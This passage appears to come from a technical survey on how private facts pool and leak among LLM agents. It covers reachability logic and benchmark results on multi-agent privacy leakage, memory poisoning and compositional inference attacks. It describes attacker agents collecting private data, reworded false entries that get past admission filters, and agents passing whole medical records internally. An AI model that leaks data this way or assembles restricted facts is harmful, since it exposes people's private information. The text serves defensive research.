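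In a communication graph, a store should be its own node. We add the link "store reads agent" for each agent that can write to the store, and "agent reads store" for each agent that can read it. The store's starting facts are whatever it contains before the run. We then compute the closure under reading as before. If the records and payments agents write to a log that the reporting agent reads, the reporting agent can reach both of them and everything already in the log.

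The alternative is to link every reader directly to every writer. With ten writers and ten readers, this takes 100 links instead of 20, and it leaves out anything that was in the store from the start. It also hides the point all the information passes through, where a designer might want to check or delete entries.

A store cannot act, so the graph should never show one store reading another directly. If a scheduled job copies one database into another, the job needs its own node. For an ordinary store, the test assumes that agents read each entry before anyone overwrites it. A "yes" can therefore overstate what agents can learn, but a "no" still holds if the graph includes every reader and writer.

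### Rules that need two inputs

The test must find what information can reach an agent and then check what that information implies when combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) analyses a step similar to the second for what AI systems can do. In that paper, a "capability" is an ability such as searching for flights, not an access right. Some capabilities require several others at once. In the paper's travel example, a system can issue an itinerary only if it can book both a flight and a hotel.

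A capability hypergraph represents such requirements as rules $(S,T)$, meaning that a system with every capability in $S$ also gets every capability in $T$. The closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ contains every capability the system can get from a starting set $A$, and a program can compute it with the method used for the bidders' if-then rules. A starting set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

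Spera's central example has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden. The only rule is $(\{u_1,u_2\},\{f\})$. Checking each agent separately would show that an agent with only $u_1$ and an agent with only $u_2$ are both safe, but would miss that they can obtain $f$ together.

A plain graph cannot represent the example, because an arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that $u$ alone is enough for $v$. Anything reachable from $A\cup B$ is then reachable from $A$ or $B$ alone, so $\mathrm{cl}(A\cup B)=\mathrm{cl}(A)\cup\mathrm{cl}(B)$, and the union of two safe sets is always safe. Drawing arrows to $f$ from both $u_1$ and $u_2$ would wrongly make each agent unsafe by itself. A designer can add a node for "both $u_1$ and $u_2$", but that node needs a rule with two inputs. A communication graph has the same limitation, since it shows that two ownership entries reach an agent but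 not what they reveal together.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known about this kind of failure for decades, and presents the work as a formal account of it for AI agents. The three-node result is correct, but two of the paper's other theorems are not well supported:

- One states that additions bring diminishing returns as a set of capabilities grows. The three-node example contradicts it. Adding $u_2$ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to $\{u_1\}$ gains two.
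- The other states that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a set is *minimally* unsafe, meaning unsafe but safe after the removal of any one member. Yet a program can settle this quickly by computing the closure of the whole set and then of the set without each member in turn.

Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still be slow because there may be exponentially many. To check only one group, a designer can skip the list and compute the closure of the group's combined capabilities once.

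Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translates these rules into Datalog, a database language made up of if-then rules. The translation gives each capability $v$ a statement $\mathsf{has}(v)$. With facts in place of capabilities, the first of the bidders' two rules and the ban on its conclusion become:

$$\mathsf{has}(\text{X owns bidder 1})\wedge\mathsf{has}(\text{X owns bidder 2})\Rightarrow\mathsf{has}(\text{one owner})$$

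$$\mathsf{has}(\text{one owner})\Rightarrow\mathsf{forbidden}$$

A starting set is safe exactly when the program does not derive $\mathsf{forbidden}$. The translation lets the designer use existing database methods. Some update the conclusions after a rule changes without recomputing everything, and others find the smallest sets of starting facts that produce a given conclusion. When the conclusion is a restricted fact, these sets show which entries the designer must keep apart.

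In this form of Datalog, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so the program cannot infer anything from the absence of a fact, such as a status note not arriving. A designer can get around this by adding "no note had arrived by the deadline" as a fact.

### From capabilities back to facts

The three-node example applies directly to facts and has the same structure as the bidders' two ownership entries. The closure of everything the agents hold corresponds to distributed knowledge, while the closure of only what can reach one agent corresponds to that agent's reachable knowledge.

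But the closure includes only what the rules can derive, while distributed knowledge includes everything that is true in all the remaining worlds. Suppose X and Y are both foreign companies, and one rule is that a bidder owned by X is foreign-owned, while another is that a bidder owned by Y is foreign-owned. Bidder 1 is then foreign-owned in all four worlds, but a program that does not have the owner's name cannot derive this because it cannot apply either rule. A "no" from the closure is therefore reliable only if the rules cover every relevant inference.

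Capabilities and facts also differ once agents have them. The payments agent can make a transfer for another agent without giving it that ability, but it cannot answer a question about who owns bidder 2 without revealing the fact. An administrator can withdraw access to a tool, but an agent that has read an entry may keep a copy. Spera's closure treats everything gained as permanent, which suits facts better than revocable capabilities.

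An agent may be able to learn a file's contents even if it can never gain the right to read the file. Bishop compares the conditions under which rights and information spread, and finds that rights travel only across bridges, while information also travels across connections. The comparison assumes that ordinary programs cannot forge or copy rights. If a right is only a password written in a file, any agent that reads the password gains the right, so rights can spread by every route that information can.

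### Permission to know and permission to share

A link shows that an agent can read a source, but not whether it should. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (Dong, 2024) separates permission to know something from permission to share it. In its example, a company has two servers. Server $a$ links users to ID numbers, and server $b$ links ID numbers to the websites visited. Data protection law lets the company sell a customer access to either server but not both, because the two together would show which sites each user visited.

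The model marks certain pairs of worlds as permitted ways to gain knowledge, and the statement $\mathsf{O}$ is true in any world that belongs to such a pair. Customer $c$ has permission to know $\varphi$ if

$$P_c\varphi \;=\; K_c\varphi\wedge\neg K_c\neg\mathsf{O}$$

In words, the customer knows $\varphi$ and cannot rule out that $\mathsf{O}$ is true. Dong reads this as knowing $\varphi$ when there is at least one permitted way to know it. Server $a$ has permission to share with $c$ if, for everything $a$ knows, $c$ would have permission to know it after the sharing.

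At first, either server may share with the customer. Once server $a$ has shared, server $b$ is no longer allowed to, even though its data and its link to the customer have not changed. Permission to share therefore depends on what the recipient already knows, so a fixed list of who may read what cannot express it.

The second part of the formula does not mention $\varphi$, so an agent is permitted to know either everything it knows or none of it. After both sales, the customer is no longer permitted to know even what it lawfully bought first. Under this definition, an agent permitted to know two facts is also permitted to know whatever follows from them. In the bidders example, the authority could not permit the reporting agent to know both owners while forbidding it to know that they are the same, so it would have to withhold at least one of the entries.

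Dong derives permission to share from permission to know, whereas earlier work often did the reverse. The order matters when agents can piece a fact together. An authority that approved each link separately and accepted any knowledge that came through an approved link would allow the sales and let them reveal browsing histories. An authority that starts from the restricted fact can check whether the links it plans to approve would expose it.

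Dong's definition of sharing depends only on what the recipient would know afterwards, but the sender may also have duties. For example, the audit agent might be allowed to know who owns bidder 2, while bank confidentiality forbids the payments agent from telling the audit agent.

To enforce "either server but not both", the company's system must block the second sale once the first has gone through. Take-grant's remove rule cannot guarantee this, because it lets a subject give up access but never forces the subject to. Blocking the second sale to each customer would still fail if two customers bought access to different servers and shared their data. The company would have to treat every group of customers who can communicate as a single buyer.

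## Experiments on whether language-model agents combine what they jointly hold

The reachability test assumes that agents reason perfectly, and a "yes" result also depends on sources disclosing everything they know. Language-model agents often do neither. Researchers have measured how far they fall short by splitting information among several agents so that they can answer a question only by combining what they hold, letting them communicate, and checking their answers.

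### A village with three ways out

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decision tasks adapted from the "hidden profile" experiments that psychologists have run on people since 1985. In each task, the facts that all members share point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining the private information that each member holds.

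In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill but not its driveway. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
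- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out West City, and those about the truck and the fire rule out East Town, so the village should go to North Hill. As with the two ownership entries in the bidders example, neither fact in a pair is enough on its own.

The agents take turns posting one or two sentences to a shared discussion, and then each agent votes. Since every agent can read every post, the reachability test gives "yes" for all four. Nobody tells the agents that they hold different facts.

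Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, running ten sessions per task. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano did no better after discussion than before it.

People also find these tasks hard. On three of them, human groups of four scored 38.5% after discussion, and people given all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% when given all the facts, so it was better than people at drawing the conclusion but worse at pooling the facts.

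### The same models in a better discussion

The agents may have scored low because they did not mention their private facts or because they could not combine them. To tell which, Li and colleagues changed how the discussion worked on 18 of the tasks.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
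| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection to the leading option in each of two rounds, then sums up and votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contains everything it holds | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the bottom row, the full-disclosure assumption holds, and the agents nearly always reach the right answer. They could combine the facts but had failed to mention them. Instructing the agents to share all information helped less. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 46.7% on the three tasks that people also tried. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 lowered the score to 13.3%.

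Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse, with accuracy falling from 51.4% for three agents to 2.3% for seven. The evidence for a steady decline is weak, because each group size was tested on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

Newer results confirm how much depends on the discussion. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench tasks on 12 open-weight models. Their system uses a controller that supplies no evidence itself. It checks how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and whether the latest message added anything new. It then chooses who speaks next and what to ask for, such as an unshared fact or a challenge to the leading answer.

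DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a model from 2026, got 43.1% of the decisions right when its agents simply took turns, 95.4% with all the facts, and 100% with a controller that followed fixed rules. Averaged over the 12 models, this controller raised accuracy from 26% to 83%, compared with 70% when the models had all the facts but no discussion. These comparisons may not be exact, because all the accuracies with a controller match fractions with a denominator of 45, which suggests those runs probably covered only part of the 65-task benchmark. But this is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

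### Split calculations and longer chains

The agents in HiddenBench do not know that they are missing information. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where the gap is obvious, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting the list when each agent has only part of it. The agents communicated by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files. The study combined 30 tasks, three channels, three models and six group sizes from 2 to 100 agents, giving 1,620 experiments.

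DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B 8.2%. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but fail to integrate it. On the easiest tasks, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partial correctness but only 62.0% for correct final answers.

Their analysis of about 300 runs found more mixed results. In 37.2% of the runs, agents submitted answers before hearing from enough others; one had contacted only 28 of 100. In 28.6%, agents had received all the data and still got the answer wrong, as when one submitted 619 instead of 620. In 29.9%, the agents did not agree on an answer. These categories overlap, but missing information was at least as common as misused information.

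The calculations also become harder as groups grow, because each new agent brings more data. The table compares groups of GPT-OSS-120B agents with a single agent that had all of the group's data.

| Tasks and group size | Single agent with all the data | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tasks, 2 agents | 96.7% | 82.0% |
| Easiest tasks, 100 agents | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Hardest tasks, 2 agents | 80.0% | 41.0% |
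| Hardest tasks, 100 agents | 10.0% | 0% |

Splitting the data between two agents causes most of their failures on the hardest tasks. In the 100-agent setting, even a single agent given all the data fails nine times in ten, so we can infer little about communication from the group's score of zero.

In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested networks where agents can message only their neighbours, so information from further away must pass through other agents. The five tasks include electing one leader, agreeing on 0 or 1, and forming groups so that no two neighbours are in the same one. A run counts as solved only if all the agents' answers fit together.

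On networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of the runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 26%. Success rates generally fell as the networks grew. In a separate test on networks of 20 to 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate dropped to almost zero at 100 agents.

Halpern and Petride's theorem shows what the agents could have learned in these tasks, even though the tasks are about coordination rather than hidden facts. Each agent had a unique name, and in the larger networks the agents had $2D+1$ rounds, where $D$ is the network's diameter. If every agent had forwarded everything it knew, $D+1$ rounds would have been enough for each to learn the whole network. They could then have applied a common rule, such as choosing as leader the agent whose name comes first alphabetically.

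In the transcripts from the smaller networks, some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours sent, including mistakes about the shape of the network.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish the sources an agent could read from those that influence its beliefs, and argue that counting all the readable sources overstates how much information a population pools. In their model, only sources an agent can read can influence it. Limited attention may therefore keep agents from learning a fact even when the computed answer is "yes", but it cannot make a "no" wrong.

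### Reports that leave out what matters

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, November 2026) distinguishes three ways communication can fail. The message format may lose the necessary information, the sender may leave it out, or the reader may misuse it. The study uses artificial tasks with exact correct answers and records which facts reached the reader.

Suppose one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each connector is equally likely to be type A or type B, independently of the other. The agents want to know whether the two match, but each may report only its own estimate of the probability that they do.

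| Ordered | Delivered | Match? | First agent's report | Second agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| A | B | No | 50% | 50% |
| B | A | No | 50% | 50% |
| B | B | Yes | 50% | 50% |

Both agents reason correctly, but their reports are the same in all four cases and so carry no information. If they exchange the connector types instead, they immediately know the answer. The agents have distributed knowledge of the answer under the intersection definition, but not under the full-communication definition if they can only make reports of this kind.

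Chu and Shen measure what the format loses by comparing the uncertainty that remains after reading the reports with the uncertainty that remains after reading the observations:

$$\Delta_P = H(Y\mid S,P^*) - H(Y\mid S,U)$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $S$ is what all the agents know, $P^*$ is the set of exact probability reports and $U$ is the set of private observations. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the connectors, the first term is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and the second is zero, so the reports lose everything the observations reveal about the match.

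Probability reports can still reveal a hidden fact. Suppose each connector is type A nine times in ten. An agent that sees type A now reports a 90% chance of a match, and an agent that sees type B reports 10%. Anyone who knows these odds can work out both types from the two reports, and therefore whether they match. Similarly, the bidders' reports about common ownership reveal nothing if X and Y are equally likely to own each bidder, but they reveal both owners if X is known to own most firms.

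In other tasks, the agents need to share only their probabilities. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor to check whether a machine is faulty. Each sensor is correct 70% of the time, and the prior probability of a fault is 50%. If two sensors indicate a fault and one does not, the agents report fault probabilities of 70%, 70% and 30%. Multiplying the odds gives $\tfrac{7}{3}\times\tfrac{7}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{7}=\tfrac{7}{3}$, or a 70% chance of a fault, which is also what the three readings together imply. This works because the sensors' errors are independent. If the agents' evidence overlaps, the calculation must correct for counting the shared evidence more than once.

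For the main test of this failure, Chu and Shen added capacity and temperature requirements to the connector task and used Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. Combining the agents' probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases for all three models. When a program forwarded the underlying specifications to a reader, the reader answered all 60 correctly.

The two Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, so their 16 errors came from the format. Pooling reports was correct 73% of the time, which is hardly better than always answering "incompatible". That answer would be correct for 46 of the 64 possible combinations, or 72%.

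### Facts that the sender omits or the reader misuses

In the lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists a yes-or-no decision for each error code, and another agent knows which code has come up. If the agent with the manual speaks first, it may need to send every entry, because any of them could be the one needed. If the other agent asks first and the manual has 64 entries, the agents need only six bits for the code and one for the reply.

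Chu and Shen tested this on 100 manuals with 16 or 64 entries. Messages could total at most 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| What the agents send | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks entries without knowing the code | 66 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| A program sends as many entries as fit | 74 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| The code first, then the entry for it | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

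An agent can answer correctly without having the information. In the top row, where Qwen3.5-27B chose which entries to send, the right entry reached the reader in only 19 cases, but the reader answered 69 correctly because there were two possible answers and a guess was often right.

A more compact encoding fit the whole manual into 64 tokens and led to correct answers in all 50 cases tested, so asking first is not always necessary. Asking first also fails if the agents do not carry it out. Gemma-4-E4B often sent no question, and the code failed to reach the agent with the manual in 32 of 50 exchanges. It scored 35 of 50, slightly below the 37 it scored when a program sent entries without waiting for a question. The reader answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry reached it.

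A reader can also receive all the information it needs and still answer incorrectly. With compact manuals of 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B received the complete manual and the code in all 25 cases but answered only 22 correctly. When Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 and kept the prompts the same, it answered all 25 correctly.

### False statements in a shared store

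In the experiments described so far, the private information was true. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when it may be false. In its Correlated Promotion Benchmark (September 2026), six agents work for six rounds with a shared store. They read assigned sources, check what the store already contains and propose new statements, and an admission rule determines which statements are added. Another agent, the reader, then answers a question using only the store.

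The study ran 100 scenarios on each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. For 553 questions, the store contained one false statement about the question and no true one. The reader asserted the false statement in 97% of these cases with Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate, and in up to 99% with the other models.

The reader predictably repeated the only available statement because it had no other source to check, but it presented that statement as fact.

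When a true statement appeared with the false one, the reader gave only the false value in 15% of 160 cases and both values in another 46 cases. The true statement may have had an advantage, because all these cases came from scenarios where an authoritative source later confirmed it. When three or more false statements appeared with a true one, the reader gave only the false value in 42% of 24 cases.

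An agent that reads such a store combines the information successfully but ends up with a false belief, like the reporting agent that relied on an out-of-date register. Knowledge must be true, so what the agents pool from the store does not count as knowledge.

Repeating the error can make it look better supported, because an admission rule that counts sources may count a copy as a second source. In the logic, a copy adds nothing, since intersecting a relation with itself leaves it unchanged. One rule in the benchmark required two independent sources and compared their wording to detect copies. It rejected every word-for-word copy of a false statement but admitted the reworded copies in 72% of scenarios.

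Accepting only authoritative types of source kept false answers to 6–9% across all scenarios. When a reworded copy of a false statement carried an authoritative label, the reader repeated the falsehood 70% of the time. Even a rule based on perfect information about who had copied whom let in false statements in 95% of the scenarios where two separate sources made the same mistake.

### What a failure to pool means for a "yes"

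A "yes" does not predict that an agent will draw the conclusion, so the failures in these experiments do not contradict it. They show that particular models, given particular instructions and a limited number of messages, did not use information available to them.

The scores also understate the risk to a restricted fact. HiddenBench reports the average share of agents that choose correctly, and AgentsNet requires the whole network to succeed, but a restriction fails if even one barred agent learns the fact. If an average of 30% of the agents in a session are right, at least one agent is right in at least 30% of sessions, and possibly in all of them. Some of those agents may only be guessing. But if a barred agent did learn a restricted fact in 30% of runs, the chance of keeping it secret through ten independent runs would be about 3%.

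The HiddenBench tasks are also harder than many real cases, because their shared facts are chosen to point to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues kept generated tasks only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at most 20% of the time before any discussion. An agent that reads "X owns bidder 1" and "X owns bidder 2" would face no such distraction. But HiddenBench asks its agents to find the answer, and an agent with no reason to compare two owners might never do so. Leakage studies look instead at private facts that agents reveal while doing something else.

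It would still be risky to rely on agents failing to combine what they jointly hold. GPT-4.1 went from 3.7% to 92.6% when its agents disclosed everything at the start, DeepSeek-v4-Pro went from 43.1% to 100% when a controller chose the speakers, and Qwen3.5-27B corrected its last three errors when it had more room to reason. In each case the model's weights stayed the same. An operator might make any of these changes just to improve the agents' work, without adding a link to the communication graph or noticing that a restricted fact had become easier to learn.

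Newer models do not always pool information better in ordinary discussion. DeepSeek-v4-Pro got fewer than half of its HiddenBench decisions right without a controller, while Gemini-2.5-Pro had scored about two-thirds a year earlier. But a designer cannot assume the next model will have the same weakness. If the reporting agent misses a match between two log entries, the authority may later give it a better model, which could find the match in the same log.

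## Experiments on how wiring affects the spread of private facts

In the pooling experiments, the agents were looking for an answer that depended on information other agents held. Private facts can also spread while agents work on something else. To measure this, researchers give private data to one agent or divide it among several, then record who receives it. The results vary widely, even between systems with the same reachability test result.

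### Six shapes with the same logical answer

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack). One agent, the target, holds an invented private document, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name and date of birth. All the agents discuss a general question they can answer without the document, such as what the identifier on an adoption certificate is for. Another agent, the attacker, has instructions to be curious and collect every type of information mentioned in the task. The models often refused when the prompt was more openly hostile.

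In each of up to ten rounds, every agent reads its neighbours' latest responses and writes a new one. The 25 documents contain 104 private items. An item counts as leaked if the attacker's final message contains it or if a separate judge model can infer it from that message.

The study used groups of four to six agents, connected in six network shapes. In a star, one hub is linked to all the other agents, and a star-ring also links the outer agents in a ring. In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other agent. The table gives the average share of items leaked in groups of six.

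| Shape | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star-ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

All six graphs are connected and every link works in both directions, so the reachability test gives "yes" for all of them. Ten rounds are enough for information to cross even the chain, whose ends are five links apart.

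Some of the differences between shapes are probably due to chance. All positions in a complete graph are equivalent, yet DeepSeek-V3.1's leak rate there ranged from 14.7% to 22.8% depending on where the attacker and target were placed. That range is wider than the gap between its best and worst shapes. GPT-4o-mini leaked most in the tree, which was one of the safest shapes for Llama.

The pattern for Llama is clearer if we group the six-agent results by the distance between attacker and target.

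| Links between attacker and target | Llama, chain | Llama, averages for other shapes | DeepSeek, chain | GPT-4o, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.3–29.5% | 13.7% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.8–15.4% | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 5.8–6.1% | 9.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 4.7% (tree only) | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1.3% | None this far apart | 6.4% | 0.3% |

Llama's leak rate at a given distance was similar in every network shape. The complete graph leaked more than the chain mainly because all its agents are neighbours. Each extra link of distance roughly halved the rate for Llama, but the second link made almost no difference for DeepSeek.

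Liu and colleagues found that leakage rose for three or four rounds and then levelled off. This means that agents on the way to the distant attackers did not repeat the data, because if every agent had passed on everything it knew, distance would only have delayed the leak. The logic can represent whether a link could carry a fact, but not how often an agent will choose to send it.

Leakage also depended on the type of fact. Dates, times and places leaked most, names seldom did, and official identifiers such as social security numbers almost never did. The graph was the same for all of these, so the difference must come from how the models handle them.

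A low leak rate does not mean that a leak is impossible. If each run had an independent 1.3% chance of leaking a particular item, the chance of at least one leak in a hundred runs would be about 73%.

### Leaks behind a clean output

MAMA counts only what appears in the attacker's final message, so it misses items that the attacker read but did not repeat. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) also records the messages between agents and the contents of their shared memory. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario typically has 29 private fields, of which the task requires about three. Any other private field that appears in a channel counts as a leak.

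Five models ran each scenario twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. After exclusions, 4,979 traces (records of what happened) remained.

| Channel | Traces with at least one leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three two-agent channels | 68.9% |

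Using two agents reduced the private data in the final output but exposed more data overall. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent, then produced a harmless appointment confirmation.

In 41.7% of all traces, an internal channel leaked but the output was clean. Among the traces that leaked, checking only the output would have missed about 60%. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that output checks miss, but it is calculated over all traces, including those with no leak.

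Attacks made little difference. Messages leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attack and in 66.3% of traces with the strongest kind of attack. The choice of model mattered more, with leak rates ranging from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

In a separate test, a filter on final outputs reduced leaks in those outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. A prototype that also redacted messages and memory cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the task completion rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

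Whether an internal leak breaches a restriction depends on whom the restriction covers. If the worker is allowed to see the whole medical record, sending all of it is unnecessary, but no barred agent learns anything. The benchmark still counts this as a leak because it tests whether agents share only what the task needs.

### Adding agents to the same task

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, changed the wiring in 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios. They ran each scenario with its original two agents and with five larger teams, whose added agents had no permission to see the protected value. The main experiment used the model Qwen3-32B and LangGraph, a software framework for coordinating agents. The table shows the results without an attacker.

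| Team | Scenarios in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|
| The original two agents | 0% |
| A coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents, all linked | 45.6% |
| Seven agents, all linked | 44.1% |
| Ten agents, all linked | 44.7% |
| A three-level hierarchy of seven | 49.9% |

The original team's value is zero by definition because it has no added agents. With an attacker inside the system, the hierarchy's rate rose only slightly, to 52.2%.

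Meanwhile, the share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure in at least one channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The seven channels measured include messages, tool calls, shared memory, logs and final outputs. Adding agents therefore changed who received the data much more than whether it leaked.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the value reached some unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the 61% figure, because a value that reaches an unauthorised recipient should also count as an unauthorised disclosure. The two measures probably count different events, so the comparison between teams is more reliable than either overall rate.

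On the same five larger teams, the rates for other models were 57–66% for GPT-5-mini, 21–24% for Llama-3.3-70B and 9–12% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. None of the three showed the peak in the hierarchy that Qwen did. Gemini rarely passed on identifiers such as account numbers, but it disclosed criminal histories in 64% of cases and internal notes in 36%, so its low average understates the risk to those kinds of information.

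### The same graph in different software

In another experiment, the researchers changed only the framework and kept the model, prompts, tools and scenarios the same. The leak rate was 43.4% with AutoGen and 0.29% with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI had rates between 21% and 26%, and the other three frameworks had rates below 0.7%. The gap between the high-leak and low-leak frameworks remained large when the researchers repeated the test with more random variation in the models' outputs.

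Each framework had its own way of coordinating agents, such as delegation, handoffs or a group chat. A group chat can show every message to every agent, while a handoff may pass on only a short request. A diagram could show both as a link between the same two agents. The experiment did not determine which features caused the difference.

A closer comparison of AutoGen and LangGraph gives a partial explanation. In the seven-agent hierarchy, the researchers found the agent that first handled the protected value and counted the links from it to the added agents.

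| Position of the added agents | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is one link away | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| All are two or more links away | 2.8% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, the value travels along a route only if each agent repeats it in a new message, and agents often do not. This resembles the drop with distance in MAMA. LangGraph keeps earlier information in a shared state that later agents can read, so distance gave no protection. The researchers consider this a likely explanation but do not rule out others, such as differences in scheduling.

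Drawing the shared state as its own node shows that agents that seemed several links apart can all read the same store. Before drawing the graph, the designer needs to know how the framework passes on information.

AutoGen leaked more than LangGraph in the eight-framework comparison, but it leaked less to added agents. Both results can be true because the first measure counts leaks in any channel, while the second counts only what reached the added agents.

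### A filter that checks the recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter called RECONS. It looks for protected values in each message or other event and replaces those the recipient isn't authorised to see. The replacement can be a code in the same format, a pseudonym or a vaguer phrase, depending on the value. They tested the filter on 405 scenarios that weren't used to develop it. The second column below gives the share of unauthorised values that got through, and the third gives the share of authorised values that reached their recipients.

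| Method | Unauthorised values remaining | Authorised values kept |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96.7% | 0% |
| Presidio, a standard tool for removing personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redact every value detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.3% | 94.1% |

RECONS stopped about as many leaks as redacting everything and kept far more of the authorised information. But the last column is based on only 303 authorised values, and ten scenarios account for almost all the difference between these two methods. The 0% for "no filter" is also strange, because leaving messages unchanged should preserve every authorised value.

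Checking the recipient contributed little to this result. When the researchers replaced that check with a fixed list of permitted fields, 29.8% of the unauthorised values and all of the authorised ones remained. Most of the advantage over full redaction therefore came from knowing which fields were permitted at all.

The filter failed to detect 95.5% of the values that got through. It missed descriptions, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, more often than values with a recognisable format. For the other 4.5%, the record did not identify a recipient, for example because the value went to a tool.

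The researchers also tried a stricter rule that blocks a value if its authorised recipient has any path to an unauthorised agent. In a small test, this rule would have blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures. The reachability test identifies where a value could spread, and in a well-connected system almost any disclosure could eventually reach an unauthorised agent. Using the test to decide on each message would stop much of the system's legitimate work.

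### Answers that reveal a fact only together

In the experiments so far, one agent held the whole private value. Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether two agents could combine their views to reconstruct a value that neither had seen. They found no confirmed case among 172,949 pairs, but the scenarios were not designed so that the protected value could be inferred from separate pieces.

Patil and colleagues did design theirs that way, using 119 scenarios. In one, an agent called Alice wants to find out who took company-funded flights to Honolulu. Her travel notes list the passengers' employee numbers. She asks one agent how each trip was paid for, another for the employees' names and departments, and a third who approved the trips. Together, the answers identify Jane Smith from marketing, who used a company voucher.

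Without the information Alice started with, the other three agents could pool their tables and still not know who flew to Honolulu. A designer who checked only the combined answers would miss the leak, so the test must include everything the questioner already knows.

The attacker, Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan of which agent to ask for what. This rules out a faulty plan as a cause of failure, but the attacker still has to carry out the plan and combine the answers. The same defending agents also received harmless questions that required combining information from several sources.

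The study tested two main defences. In the theory-of-mind defence, each agent uses the questioner's past queries to estimate what the questioner is trying to learn, and refuses to answer if the questioner seems to be collecting a sensitive combination of facts. In the consensus defence, the agents share records of the questioner's queries and the answers given, and any agent can veto an answer. In the table, the first number is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

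| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
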